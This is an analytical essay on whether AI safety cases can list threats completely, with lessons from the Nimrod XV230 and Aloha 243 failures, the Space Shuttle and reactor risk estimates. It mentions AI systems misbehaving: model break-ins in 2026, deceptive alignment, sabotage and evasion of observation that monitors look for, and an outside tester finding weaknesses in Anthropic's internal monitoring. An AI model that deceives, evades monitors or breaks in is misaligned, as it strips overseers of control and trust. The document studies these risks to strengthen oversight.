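A developer could roughly estimate *m* by testing its searchers on problems it already knows about. It could describe its systems as they stood a year ago to people who don't know what happened next, then count how many of the later problems they predict. This test would probably overstate the searchers' ability, because it could include only problems that somebody eventually noticed.

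Anthropic has one unplanned result of this kind. The Next Web reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging. The filters were still off in February, when Anthropic's report left these platforms out. Anthropic later found no clearly concerning misuse, but it acknowledged an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its rating of the February risk in this area from very low to low.

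That was the right direction to move in, and the formula can illustrate how far. Suppose we had thought it equally likely that Anthropic's searches overlook 30% or 90% of what is there, an average of 60%. With a prior of 0.5 that the list is complete, finding nothing would raise the probability to 0.63. Now suppose we learn of one oversight. The worse kind of search is three times as likely to produce it, so the average rises to 75% and the probability drops to 0.57. However, the case concerned misuse by people, so it bears on misalignment only if Anthropic looks for both kinds of threat in similar ways.

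### Estimating unseen kinds from those seen once

Prior opinions about the number of missing things are hard to defend, so a method that doesn't need them is attractive. The statistician I. J. Good published one in 1953, based on an idea from Alan Turing. If *n*₁ kinds of thing have turned up exactly once in *N* observations, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly *n*₁ ÷ *N*.

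To see why, take a kind that has probability *p* of turning up each time. It is still unseen after *N* observations with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the expected chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind is

Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ

added up over all the kinds there are. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is *N* × Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing this by *N* gives almost the same sum, so the kinds we have seen once can stand in for those we have never seen. We do not need to know how many kinds exist.

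If a developer sorted 200 incident reports into 30 kinds, and 14 of those kinds had occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next report would be of a new kind would be 14 ÷ 200, or 7%. This estimate doesn't measure how bad a new kind of incident would be, and the only catastrophic kind might be one that hasn't occurred yet.

The method works when the observations are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. Those conditions are reasonably approximated by reports of attempts to bypass one model's filters over a month or two. The method fails when a developer releases a new model, and it cannot account for failures that nobody notices, since they never enter the sample.

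The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. The four break-ins in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) all followed from the same set-up mistake. If we classify them by that mistake, they are one kind seen four times, and the estimated chance of seeing a new kind is zero. But they could also be four kinds seen once each, based on what each model did, and the estimate would then be 100%. Four incidents are far too few for the method to be useful.

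Still, the reasoning behind it is useful where there is no real sample. thezvi reports that a METR staff member tried to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. thezvi first took this as good news and then, rightly, as bad news. If a new searcher quickly finds several weaknesses that weren't already known, there are probably more. The new ones were milder, which is somewhat reassuring.

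A group of people makes a threat list by writing down what occurs to them, which is nothing like drawing a sample from the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Anthropic's two claims about its list

In February, Anthropic explicitly declined to argue "that our limited taxonomy of risks is sufficient", and limited its claim to the eight routes and others that similar safeguards would address. In August, Claim 7 was headed "Threat modeling is sufficient".

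The word "sufficient" is ambiguous. Anthropic may mean only that the list is good enough for limiting the total risk, which is close to what it said in February. But the list had barely changed. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the 2025 pilot report had nine "representative" pathways and took six months and information from hundreds of people to produce. The August report uses the same eight pathways as February's.

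The inference behind a claim like this can be set out in four steps:

1. Capable people searched for ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe.
2. They found eight, and no others of similar importance.
3. A search like theirs would probably have found any other important one.
4. So the risk through other routes is small.

Anthropic can document the first two steps. The third is an assumption about *m*, and the evidence from the months between the reports is mixed. Nobody added a ninth route, which slightly supports the assumption, but the oversight about the feedback platforms counts against it.

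thezvi calls the threat modelling useful and necessary but not sufficient. One objection is that having an answer to eight listed threats means little if people developed the answers with those eight in mind. They would mean more if the eight were a "held out test set", the term in machine learning for examples kept back during training to see how well a model copes with new ones. thezvi also complains that Anthropic tends to rule out the clearest form of a danger and then treat the danger as a whole as unlikely. And more depends on Claim 7 than the risk through other routes, since by thezvi's account Anthropic also refers back to it when arguing that it would catch irreversible kinds of harm.

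Anthropic gave the best defence in February, arguing that safeguards can stop a threat nobody has listed. It rated each route by how often a model would have to misbehave and how complex its actions would have to be. A route that needs frequent misbehaviour requires a consistent goal, which the alignment assessment should reveal. A route that needs complex actions gives an unskilled model many chances to get caught. Both points also apply to routes that nobody has thought of.

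This defence is good for many unlisted routes, but weaker for any that need only one or two simple actions. Anthropic says that the less a route depends on frequency and complexity, the more it needs to discuss safeguards specific to that route, and nobody can design those for a route they haven't imagined. None of the eight listed routes is rated low for both frequency and complexity, although one is rated "varied", so the list hardly tests the defence against such simple routes.

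The general safeguards are also uneven. Anthropic rated monitoring as only weak protection for three of the eight routes, but rated the model's lack of harmful inclinations as moderate or strong protection for all eight. Protection against an unlisted route would therefore depend mainly on the assumption that the model doesn't want to cause harm, which helps little if the model causes harm through recklessness.

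The monitors check both for general signs of trouble, such as deception, sabotage of the assigned task or attempts to avoid observation, and for anything that contributes to the eight routes. thezvi would add a category for anything the monitor cannot explain, and criticises Anthropic for exempting steps in which the model uses no tools. Adding that category and monitoring those steps would both help with threats that nobody has listed, because neither requires guessing what the threat will be.

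How general the safeguards are can matter more than how complete the list is. In the worked example, the blind spot leaves a 47% chance that the list is missing a serious route. If the safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm from such a route, the expected harm is about 5% of what it would be if a route were certainly missing and there were no safeguards against it. With the better search but safeguards that prevent only half the harm, it is about 12%. Anthropic could measure how general its safeguards are by asking people who have never seen its list to invent ways of causing a catastrophe, then testing these in simulation against the current safeguards.

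## Why have safety cases failed in other industries?

Nobody can yet check Anthropic's list of threats against what its models eventually do. Older industries have safety cases whose outcomes are known, and the best documented is for a British military aircraft.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of fire and smoke 11 minutes later. They sent their last radio message five minutes after that, and a pilot flying above then saw the aircraft explode. All 14 people on board died.

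The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a duct carrying very hot air through a bay with no fire suppression. The manufacturers had created the danger in three steps, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending it in about 1979 and adding permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989.

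The Nimrod's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, listed the fatal hazard as number H73. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how it was handled. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with H73 in both groups. BAE's managers hid how much was unfinished at the handover meetings. A Ministry of Defence team that had not read the reports carefully then rated H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

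Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork to complete.

Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than it seemed. The aircraft had carried the permanent refuelling equipment for only about half that time. The RAF had also begun to fly its Nimrods much harder in the late 1990s, when they were already old. And the record included warnings. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people came to see leaks as normal. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Anthropic's argument from the good record of earlier models has the same weak points, so it matters that the company wrote down the conditions under which it stops applying.

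The assumption that the Nimrod was safe did the most damage by weakening the search for hazards. Someone confident that an aircraft is safe can still change their mind if they look hard and find a hot duct beside a fuel tank. On the Nimrod, people looked less hard because they were already confident, and the finished safety case then seemed to confirm their assumption.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. In a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he complained of documents padded to justify an invoice and of consultants who had perhaps never seen the aircraft. The people who flew and repaired the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss had no part in the aircraft's safety case, and very few knew it existed. He also called such cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them set out to argue that an aircraft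 was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless thought safety cases were invaluable when done properly. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, keep them short, and call them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming that a system was safe. The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), but Feakins and colleagues report that it later examined and rejected risk cases.

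### Is the method itself to blame?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that asking even careful engineers to make the case for safety invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and overlook the rest. A determined author can find some evidence of safety for almost any system. Leveson recommends that engineers try to show that the system is dangerous, and treat it as safe only to the extent that they fail. She also objects to writing the argument after the design is finished, when changes are expensive.

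Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, reject part of this. They point out that engineers do not always write the case at the end, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

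Leveson also complains that hardly anyone has shown that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues concede this too, writing that industries adopt the method for its "face validity", meaning that it looks as though it should work. As evidence against the method, Leveson noted that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a consultant, singled out this "bold statement" in his *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The comparison is weak, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, and Britain imposed safety cases on the industry because of an earlier terrible accident.

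Better evidence would be hard to get. Suppose an industry has one major accident every ten years on average, and safety cases halve the rate. The chance of a decade without one rises from about 37% to about 61%. An accident-free decade after safety cases are introduced is therefore only weak evidence that they worked, and regulators usually change several other things at the same time.

Leveson's criticism of how people reason in safety cases has firmer support. William Greenwell and three colleagues found faulty reasoning in real safety arguments, including one for flying aircraft closer together over Europe and one for storing nuclear waste in Swiss clay. Their paper *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) sorts the faults that reviewers should look for into groups, such as circular arguments, misuse of statistics and the omission of important evidence. One fault, the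 argument from ignorance, is to treat a lack of evidence for a hazard as proof that there is none, however little anyone has looked.

In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list replied to Leveson that plenty of systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the arguments for their safety are badly flawed. A badly flawed argument doesn't show that a system is unsafe, but it gives readers no reason for confidence, so they have to find one elsewhere.

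### Safety work that could not have revealed danger

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), Drew Rae and Rob Alexander discuss safety activities that make people more confident even though they could not have revealed a problem. A search for fallacies can miss this. QinetiQ's approval is an extreme case. An adviser who signs without reading the reports will sign for a dangerous aircraft as readily as for a safe one, so the signature should not change anyone's opinion of the aircraft. But it did reassure people, who reasonably assumed that the adviser had read them.

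Anyone can check for this by asking what would have happened if the system had been dangerous. The question is easy to answer for a signature but harder for an elaborate test, where the answer depends on a theory of how the system might fail. If that theory is wrong, even an honest and expensive test can miss the danger, as QinetiQ did.

In *"737-Cabriolet"* (2011), the sociologist John Downer uses the term "epistemic accidents" for disasters that happen because engineers relied on a belief they had good reason to hold, but which turned out to be false. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988 about 18 feet of the roof tore off a Boeing 737 as it flew between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant was swept out and died.

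Boeing's engineers knew that repeated pressurisation makes metal crack, so they fixed straps to the inside of the fuselage about ten inches apart. A growing crack would turn sideways when it reached a strap, opening a small flap of skin that let the air out gently. The design was meant to survive a crack 40 inches long. Boeing also pressurised a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it expected a 737 to make. The Aloha aircraft had made just under 90,000 flights.

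The designers assumed that a crack would grow largely by itself through sound metal. On the Aloha aircraft, the glue in a long joint between two skin panels had failed, and salty air had corroded the metal. The rivets then carried the load that the glue should have shared. Tiny cracks started at many rivet holes in the same row and joined into a tear that ran past the straps. Boeing's test section was new and its glue was sound, so the engineers would have learned little more about an old aircraft in Hawaii by running another 150,000 cycles.

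The failure was partly foreseeable. Boeing had warned airlines about the glue years earlier, and in 1987 the US regulator had ordered inspections of some of these joints. The official investigators mainly blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for failing to find the damage. Still, the people who wrote those warnings also relied on the straps to make a missed crack survivable.

Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in new kinds of technology, where engineers are furthest from their past experience. He also expects an accident of this kind to recur until somebody understands it, because every aircraft of the same design shares the mistake. Engineers do learn from each accident, which is partly why aviation has become very safe, but an industry can rely on this only if it can survive its accidents.

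XV230 and Flight 243 therefore call for different remedies. More careful work on a hazard already listed would have saved the Nimrod. Boeing's engineers had worked carefully, but they needed someone to question a theory that had worked well for them.

### Searching for reasons to doubt

Supporters of safety cases have responded to Leveson by building the search for objections into the method. They call an objection a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a claim or the step from the evidence to the claim. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute proposed that confidence in a claim should grow only as engineers find and remove defeaters.

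They look for doubts about the claim, the evidence, and the step from the evidence to the claim. For the chatbot with 10,000 clean tests, a doubt about the claim might be that the chatbot gives harmful replies in Welsh. A doubt about the evidence might be that the automatic grader misses sarcasm, and a doubt about the step between them might be that the public will send different messages from the testers. The staff remove the first doubt by testing in Welsh, then work through the others. If they have thought of ten doubts and removed eight, their confidence is "eight out of ten". This score counts the doubts removed and does not mean that the claim has an 80% chance of being true.

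The method directly addresses confirmation bias by rewarding people for thinking of objections. Applied honestly to the Nimrod, it would have shown H73 as a doubt that nobody had removed. But the count leaves out any doubt that nobody has thought of. A team that thinks of three doubts and removes them all scores three out of three, while a more imaginative team that removes 27 out of 30 appears to have work left to do. Stanford's objection to elimination in science applies here almost unchanged.

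Elimination can sometimes help indirectly with an unknown failure. Darwin's critics rejected his theory of heredity without thinking of the right alternative. A reviewer at Boeing could likewise have asked whether anyone had tested an old, corroded fuselage, without foreseeing that cracks would join up along a row of rivets. A reviewer can often tell from the test report alone which conditions the evidence does not cover, but will miss a condition that nobody suspects matters. Flight tests vary the weather and the load, but not conditions that everyone assumes are irrelevant.

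Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed the approach further in Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases. Authors must record the doubts they considered and how they answered them. They must also state counterclaims, such as "the chatbot gives harmful replies", and ask whether the evidence is much more likely if the claim is true than if the counterclaim is. For important systems, somebody may write a whole countercase arguing that the system is unsafe.

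Comparing the claim with a counterclaim would have shown that QinetiQ's signature did not support the claim. But the comparison is only as good as the counterclaim. The chatbot's clean tests are strong evidence against frequent harmful replies, but almost no evidence against slow harm to lonely users. Authors who never think of the second counterclaim will record that the evidence is excellent.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that a model cannot give dangerous help to hackers. Because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, the paper recommends adding outside challengers to the search for defeaters, with the explicit job of finding flaws. This should remove much of the bias that comes from wanting to release a product, but challengers who trained in the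 same places as the developers may not bring in new ideas.

They also suggest ranking the doubts by how much each could weaken the argument, how likely it is to prove justified and how much effort it would take to settle. This is sensible when staff are short of time. But the people estimating the likelihood share the developer's view of the system, so they may put a doubt that seems far-fetched to them at the bottom of the list. The Nimrod team made this kind of estimate when it judged H73 "Tolerable".

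### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in the conclusion. They took a fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which have to be true. If the components are independent and each has probability *p*, the whole fragment has probability *p*⁷. A more cautious method, which does not need independence, adds up the doubts, so that the conclusion has a probability of at least

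1 − 7(1 − *p*)

By either method, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. With 95% confidence in each component, the first method gives the fragment a probability of only 70%, and the second guarantees only that the probability is at least 65%. A full safety case may have dozens of components. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% confidence in claims about future events, though they note that an argument with several separate lines of support for the same claim might do better.

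To estimate the individual probabilities, they tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see each other's reasons and revise. They used language models as the experts, which makes the procedure easier to repeat and inspect, but it can still give a wrong estimate every time.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, examined the published techniques for calculating confidence. The inventors had usually supported their technique with one worked example that gave a plausible answer, and had seldom tested it by experiment or against historical data. Graydon and Holloway showed with other examples that the techniques could give implausible answers. They concluded that nobody should rely on such numbers when approving a critical system until there is better evidence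 that the techniques work. Assurance 2.0 partly guards against misuse by calculating a probability only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound.

That safeguard doesn't account for a missing component, because a missing component adds no doubt to the sum. Suppose the fragment also relies on an unstated eighth claim, that hackers will use the model only in ways somebody has imagined, which has an 80% chance of being true. The real figure is then about 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%, but the calculation still gives 95%.

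One of the template's two main claims is that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", which covers the attacks that are hardest to list in advance. Feakins and colleagues object that the template places evidence directly beneath this claim, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. Attaching a high probability to that evidence would hide the most doubtful step in the case, which is the inference from the evidence to the claim.

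### Does the method transfer to AI?

AI developers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation or nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification holds only if developers also adopt the practices that accompanied safety cases in those industries. The main practice they find missing is hazard analysis over a system's whole life, in which engineers identify everything that could cause harm, try to remove it through design, reduce what they cannot remove, and record the remaining risk and who accepted it.

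A hazard log, the running list that engineers keep of hazards and their remedies, could have helped when Anthropic decided to train Mythos 5 without the tasks that teach a model to accept failure. The log would have listed the hazard those tasks were reducing, and a named person would have had to accept the extra risk of leaving them out. This would have required no new theory of AI, but it would have worked only if staff already saw the tasks as a safety measure.

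Feakins and colleagues also disagree with researchers at AISI, who they say treat arguments about a company's organisation and culture as relevant only to weak models. They think instead that a safe organisation matters more as models become more capable and harder to understand. The Nimrod case supports this view, because the physical danger was simple but went uncorrected due to budget cuts, constant reorganisation and people who relied on others to have read the documents.

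AI safety cases have often covered only catastrophes, such as events that kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. In other industries, a hazard is any potential source of harm. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it causes billions of dollars in damage. The break-ins of summer 2026 were far less serious than a catastrophe of that scale, just as the burst duct of 2004 was far less serious than the loss of an aircraft. An organisation that records only catastrophes will miss the small incidents that might warn of one.

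Their example shows the limits of the remedy. They sketch a safety case whose top claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophe, and support it by controlling two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction. The sketch is meant only to show the form, but a real case built this way would still need a reason to think that its list of hazards was complete enough. Analysing the listed hazards over a longer period would not provide that reason.

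In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Austin Long (2026), a PhD student among York's safety engineers, doubts that safety cases can be applied to advanced AI at all until we answer the scientific questions of agent foundations, a field that tries to say precisely what an agent is and what it means for one to have goals. The difficulty begins with the first step of any safety case, drawing a boundary around the system. If engineers draw it too tightly, nobody deals with some of the risks they are responsible for, but if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they cannot control.

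The boundary of a braking system is fairly obvious, but the boundary of an AI agent may move while the agent works. One of AISI's agents left public messages that later agents found and used, so those messages arguably became part of the system. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case faced a simpler version of this problem when they could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory.

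Engineers next specify the conditions under which they claim the system is safe, such as a self-driving car on a dry motorway. They usually consider intended use and leave deliberate attacks to others. A general-purpose model has no comparably limited set of conditions, and a misaligned one might itself behave like an attacker. Even narrow conditions can be hard to guarantee. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the models had internet access even though the tests specified that they had none.

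Long's argument is strongest for the list of hazards. An engineer looking for fire risks on a Nimrod knows that fire needs fuel, heat and air, and so can go through the aircraft bay by bay and ask where the three could meet. AI researchers have no equally well-tested account of what a dangerous goal needs in order to form, so they can't search for one in the same systematic way. Much of the rest of the method, such as keeping a hazard log or asking the people who run a system what worries them, can start now.

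## How should a risk estimate allow for a flawed argument?

When experts calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, the figure holds only if their reasoning is right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to adjust such a figure to allow for a mistake in that reasoning. Readers can make the adjustment without knowing what the mistake is, which makes the method useful for AI, where some hazards may still be unknown.

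### The correction

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The experts have estimated *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is sound, but a decision depends on *P*(*X*). The argument is either sound or not, so

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* and *A*) + *P*(*X* and not *A*)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each part gives

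*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

*P*(not *A*) is the probability of argument failure, meaning that the argument's assumptions, theory or calculation are wrong, so its stated probability does not apply. *P*(*X* | not *A*) is the fallback probability, the probability of harm one should hold if the argument has failed. A failed argument removes one reason for thinking a system safe, but it does not make the system dangerous. People then have to fall back on whatever else they know.

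Suppose a developer's argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. We think the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and the fallback probability is 1 in 100. Then

*P*(*X*) = 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00109

or about 1 in 900. More than nine-tenths of this comes from the possibility that the argument has failed. The developer could run many more tests of the same kind and make the argument's own figure a hundred times smaller, and the corrected risk would barely move:

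| Argument's own figure | Chance it has failed | Fallback probability | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 5,300 |

The developer can lower the risk estimate much more by giving people reason to trust the argument, or by adding protection that would still work if the argument were wrong, than by strengthening the argument's conclusion. Even a proof that catastrophe is impossible would leave a risk of 1 in 1,000 if we thought the proof had a 10% chance of being flawed, and that catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening if it was.

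Doubt about an argument can also lower a risk estimate, because the formula moves every estimate towards the fallback probability. If the developer had put the risk at 1 in 10, the same correction would have lowered it to 9.1%. Doubt raises the estimate in the example because 1 in 10,000 is far below the fallback.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three parts. The theory is the general background knowledge, which may include the accepted practice of a research field. The model applies that theory to the case at hand, and the calculation produces a number from the model. In the chatbot example, the theory is that harm comes from individual replies. The model is that the public's messages are similar to the test messages, and the calculation converts 10,000 clean tests into an upper limit of 3 harmful replies in 10,000.

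If *T*, *M* and *C* mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, then

*P*(*A*) = *P*(*T*) × *P*(*M* | *T*) × *P*(*C*)

The formula assumes that arithmetic errors are equally likely whether or not the theory is right. With values of 95%, 96% and 99%, the argument has about a 90% chance of being sound. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's physics is adequate for predicting an asteroid's path although it is not strictly true.

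Calculation errors are the easiest to count. Studies suggest that hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a wrong dose can kill. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11% of the statistical results, though most came from rounding or copying. Some errors stay hidden until conditions change. A bug in a standard search routine in the programming language Java went unnoticed for nine years because it caused problems only in extremely long lists.

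Ord and colleagues cite the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo as a case of a failed model. Its designers expected an explosion of 4–8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The explosion was larger than expected because their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, though they understood the physics well enough to have included them.

Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20–40 million years from the rate at which it loses heat. He left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered, so he could not have found the error by working more carefully. Stanford's unconceived alternatives would cause this kind of failure. Its probability is the hardest to estimate, since a count of past slips in arithmetic has little bearing on it.

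### The safety of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the dispute over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

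That analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues conclude that this easily overshadows the stated risk of 2 in a billion, but they leave out the fallback probability. Multiplied by that probability, the 0.3% exceeds the stated risk only if the fallback is above about 1 in 1.5 million. It may well be, but that has to be argued separately.

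The analysis did turn out to have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. When they corrected for this, they arrived at an even lower figure, less than 1 in a trillion per year. So the experts had missed a flaw in an important safety argument, but their conclusion was still right.

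The later worry was that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Europe might create a black hole. Most physicists assumed that any such black hole would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts. In a safety study, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano agreed that black holes should evaporate, but added two arguments in case they did not. First, a black hole that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have already made similar black holes that got stuck inside the Earth and other bodies, with no ill effect. Second, they calculated that even a stable, neutral black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or be of a kind that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each added argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails, unless they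 all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

Ord and colleagues still thought the study was not enough. About 6.5 billion people were alive at the time, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster had to be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. They assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, which was generous to the study. The probability of disaster if the argument was flawed then had to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued that it was.

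Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that number as an overall estimate of risk. The physicists' best defence is that the dense stars still exist, an observation that would count for something even if much of the theory were wrong. The fallback could therefore be well below 0.15%. A developer with a new AI model has no equivalent of cosmic rays, because the same experiment has not already happened billions of times in nature.

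### Measurements and reactors

To use the formula, we need to estimate how often expert arguments fail. Retractions give a lower limit, because many serious flaws never lead to one. About 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers are retracted, but one statistical estimate that Ord and colleagues cite suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

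Physical constants provide a better test, because later physicists measure them more precisely. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2012, first published in 1986) compared old values of constants such as the speed of light with newer ones. If the uncertainties reported with the old values were right and errors followed the usual bell curve, the new value would be more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one about 2% of the time. New values often fell outside the old error margins. People do worse still when they estimate quantities by judgement. When experts or members of the public give a range that they are 98% sure contains the answer, the answer typically falls outside it 20–45% of the time.

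*Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* uses records of past errors to correct reported uncertainties. It treats the true uncertainty as an unknown multiple of the reported one. If that multiple varies enough, the chance of a large error falls off exponentially, which is much slower than under a bell curve. The chance of an error larger than five standard deviations is about 1 in 1.7 million under a bell curve, but about 1 in 150 under a simple exponential curve, where the chance of an error larger than *x* standard deviations is *e*⁻ˣ. Modest doubt about the reported uncertainty hardly changes the chance of ordinary errors, but it can make extreme ones thousands of times more likely.

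The comparison with safety arguments is loose, because a physicist who misjudges an error margin has usually still measured the right thing, while a safety argument can fail by omitting the danger altogether.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first detailed calculation of its kind, predicted that an American reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett compare this prediction with the record in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a paper written for NASA. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents with melted cores, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened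 within about 4,000 reactor-years, at ten times the predicted rate.

Three accidents is a small number, and if the predicted rate had been right for every reactor, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more. The study was also about American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor with a very different design. But the causes are informative. Benjamin and colleagues think that only Fukushima came from a kind of danger the study had properly included. At Three Mile Island, the operators got too little help from the instruments to work out what was wrong, and at Chernobyl the operators did things that no analysis of the time covered. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,080 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction, so the study's estimate may have been about right for the dangers it listed.

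### The Space Shuttle

Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a later NASA study, used what the agency had learned from 30 years of flights to estimate what the risk had actually been. It was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with Challenger's last, according to a news report on the space history site collectSPACE.

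The managers' figure was therefore about 10,000 times too low. The shuttle survived its first 24 flights, which the retrospective figures give only a 7% chance, so those figures may be somewhat too high. But even the engineers' estimate looks optimistic. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* explains why nobody had corrected the managers. Early risk estimates for the Apollo Moon programme had been disturbingly high, so NASA stopped making them to avoid alarming the public. It also avoided such analysis for the shuttle.

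A proper analysis would have helped, but it would still have understated the risk. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed calculation would have given then. The difference came mainly from the dangers that destroyed Challenger and later Columbia. Engineers already knew that cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, and that foam falling from the fuel tank could damage the shuttle. They had underrated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well. AI researchers made a similar mistake before the break-ins of 2026.

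Unmanned rockets show the same early risk. Among 19 families of rocket that first flew between 1957 and 1998, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches up to 1999. Benjamin and colleagues use these records to suggest how much a project should add to its calculated risk for dangers that are unknown or underrated:

- nothing, once a system has been through at least 125 flights or similar cycles and its risk has levelled off
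- about as much again, for a new system with little time pressure and no significantly new technology
- about four times the calculated risk, for a system with new technology, significant time pressure, a hierarchical management and a budget or schedule that matters at least as much as safety
- up to nine times the calculated risk, if the time pressure is extreme and the technology goes well beyond what the organisation understands

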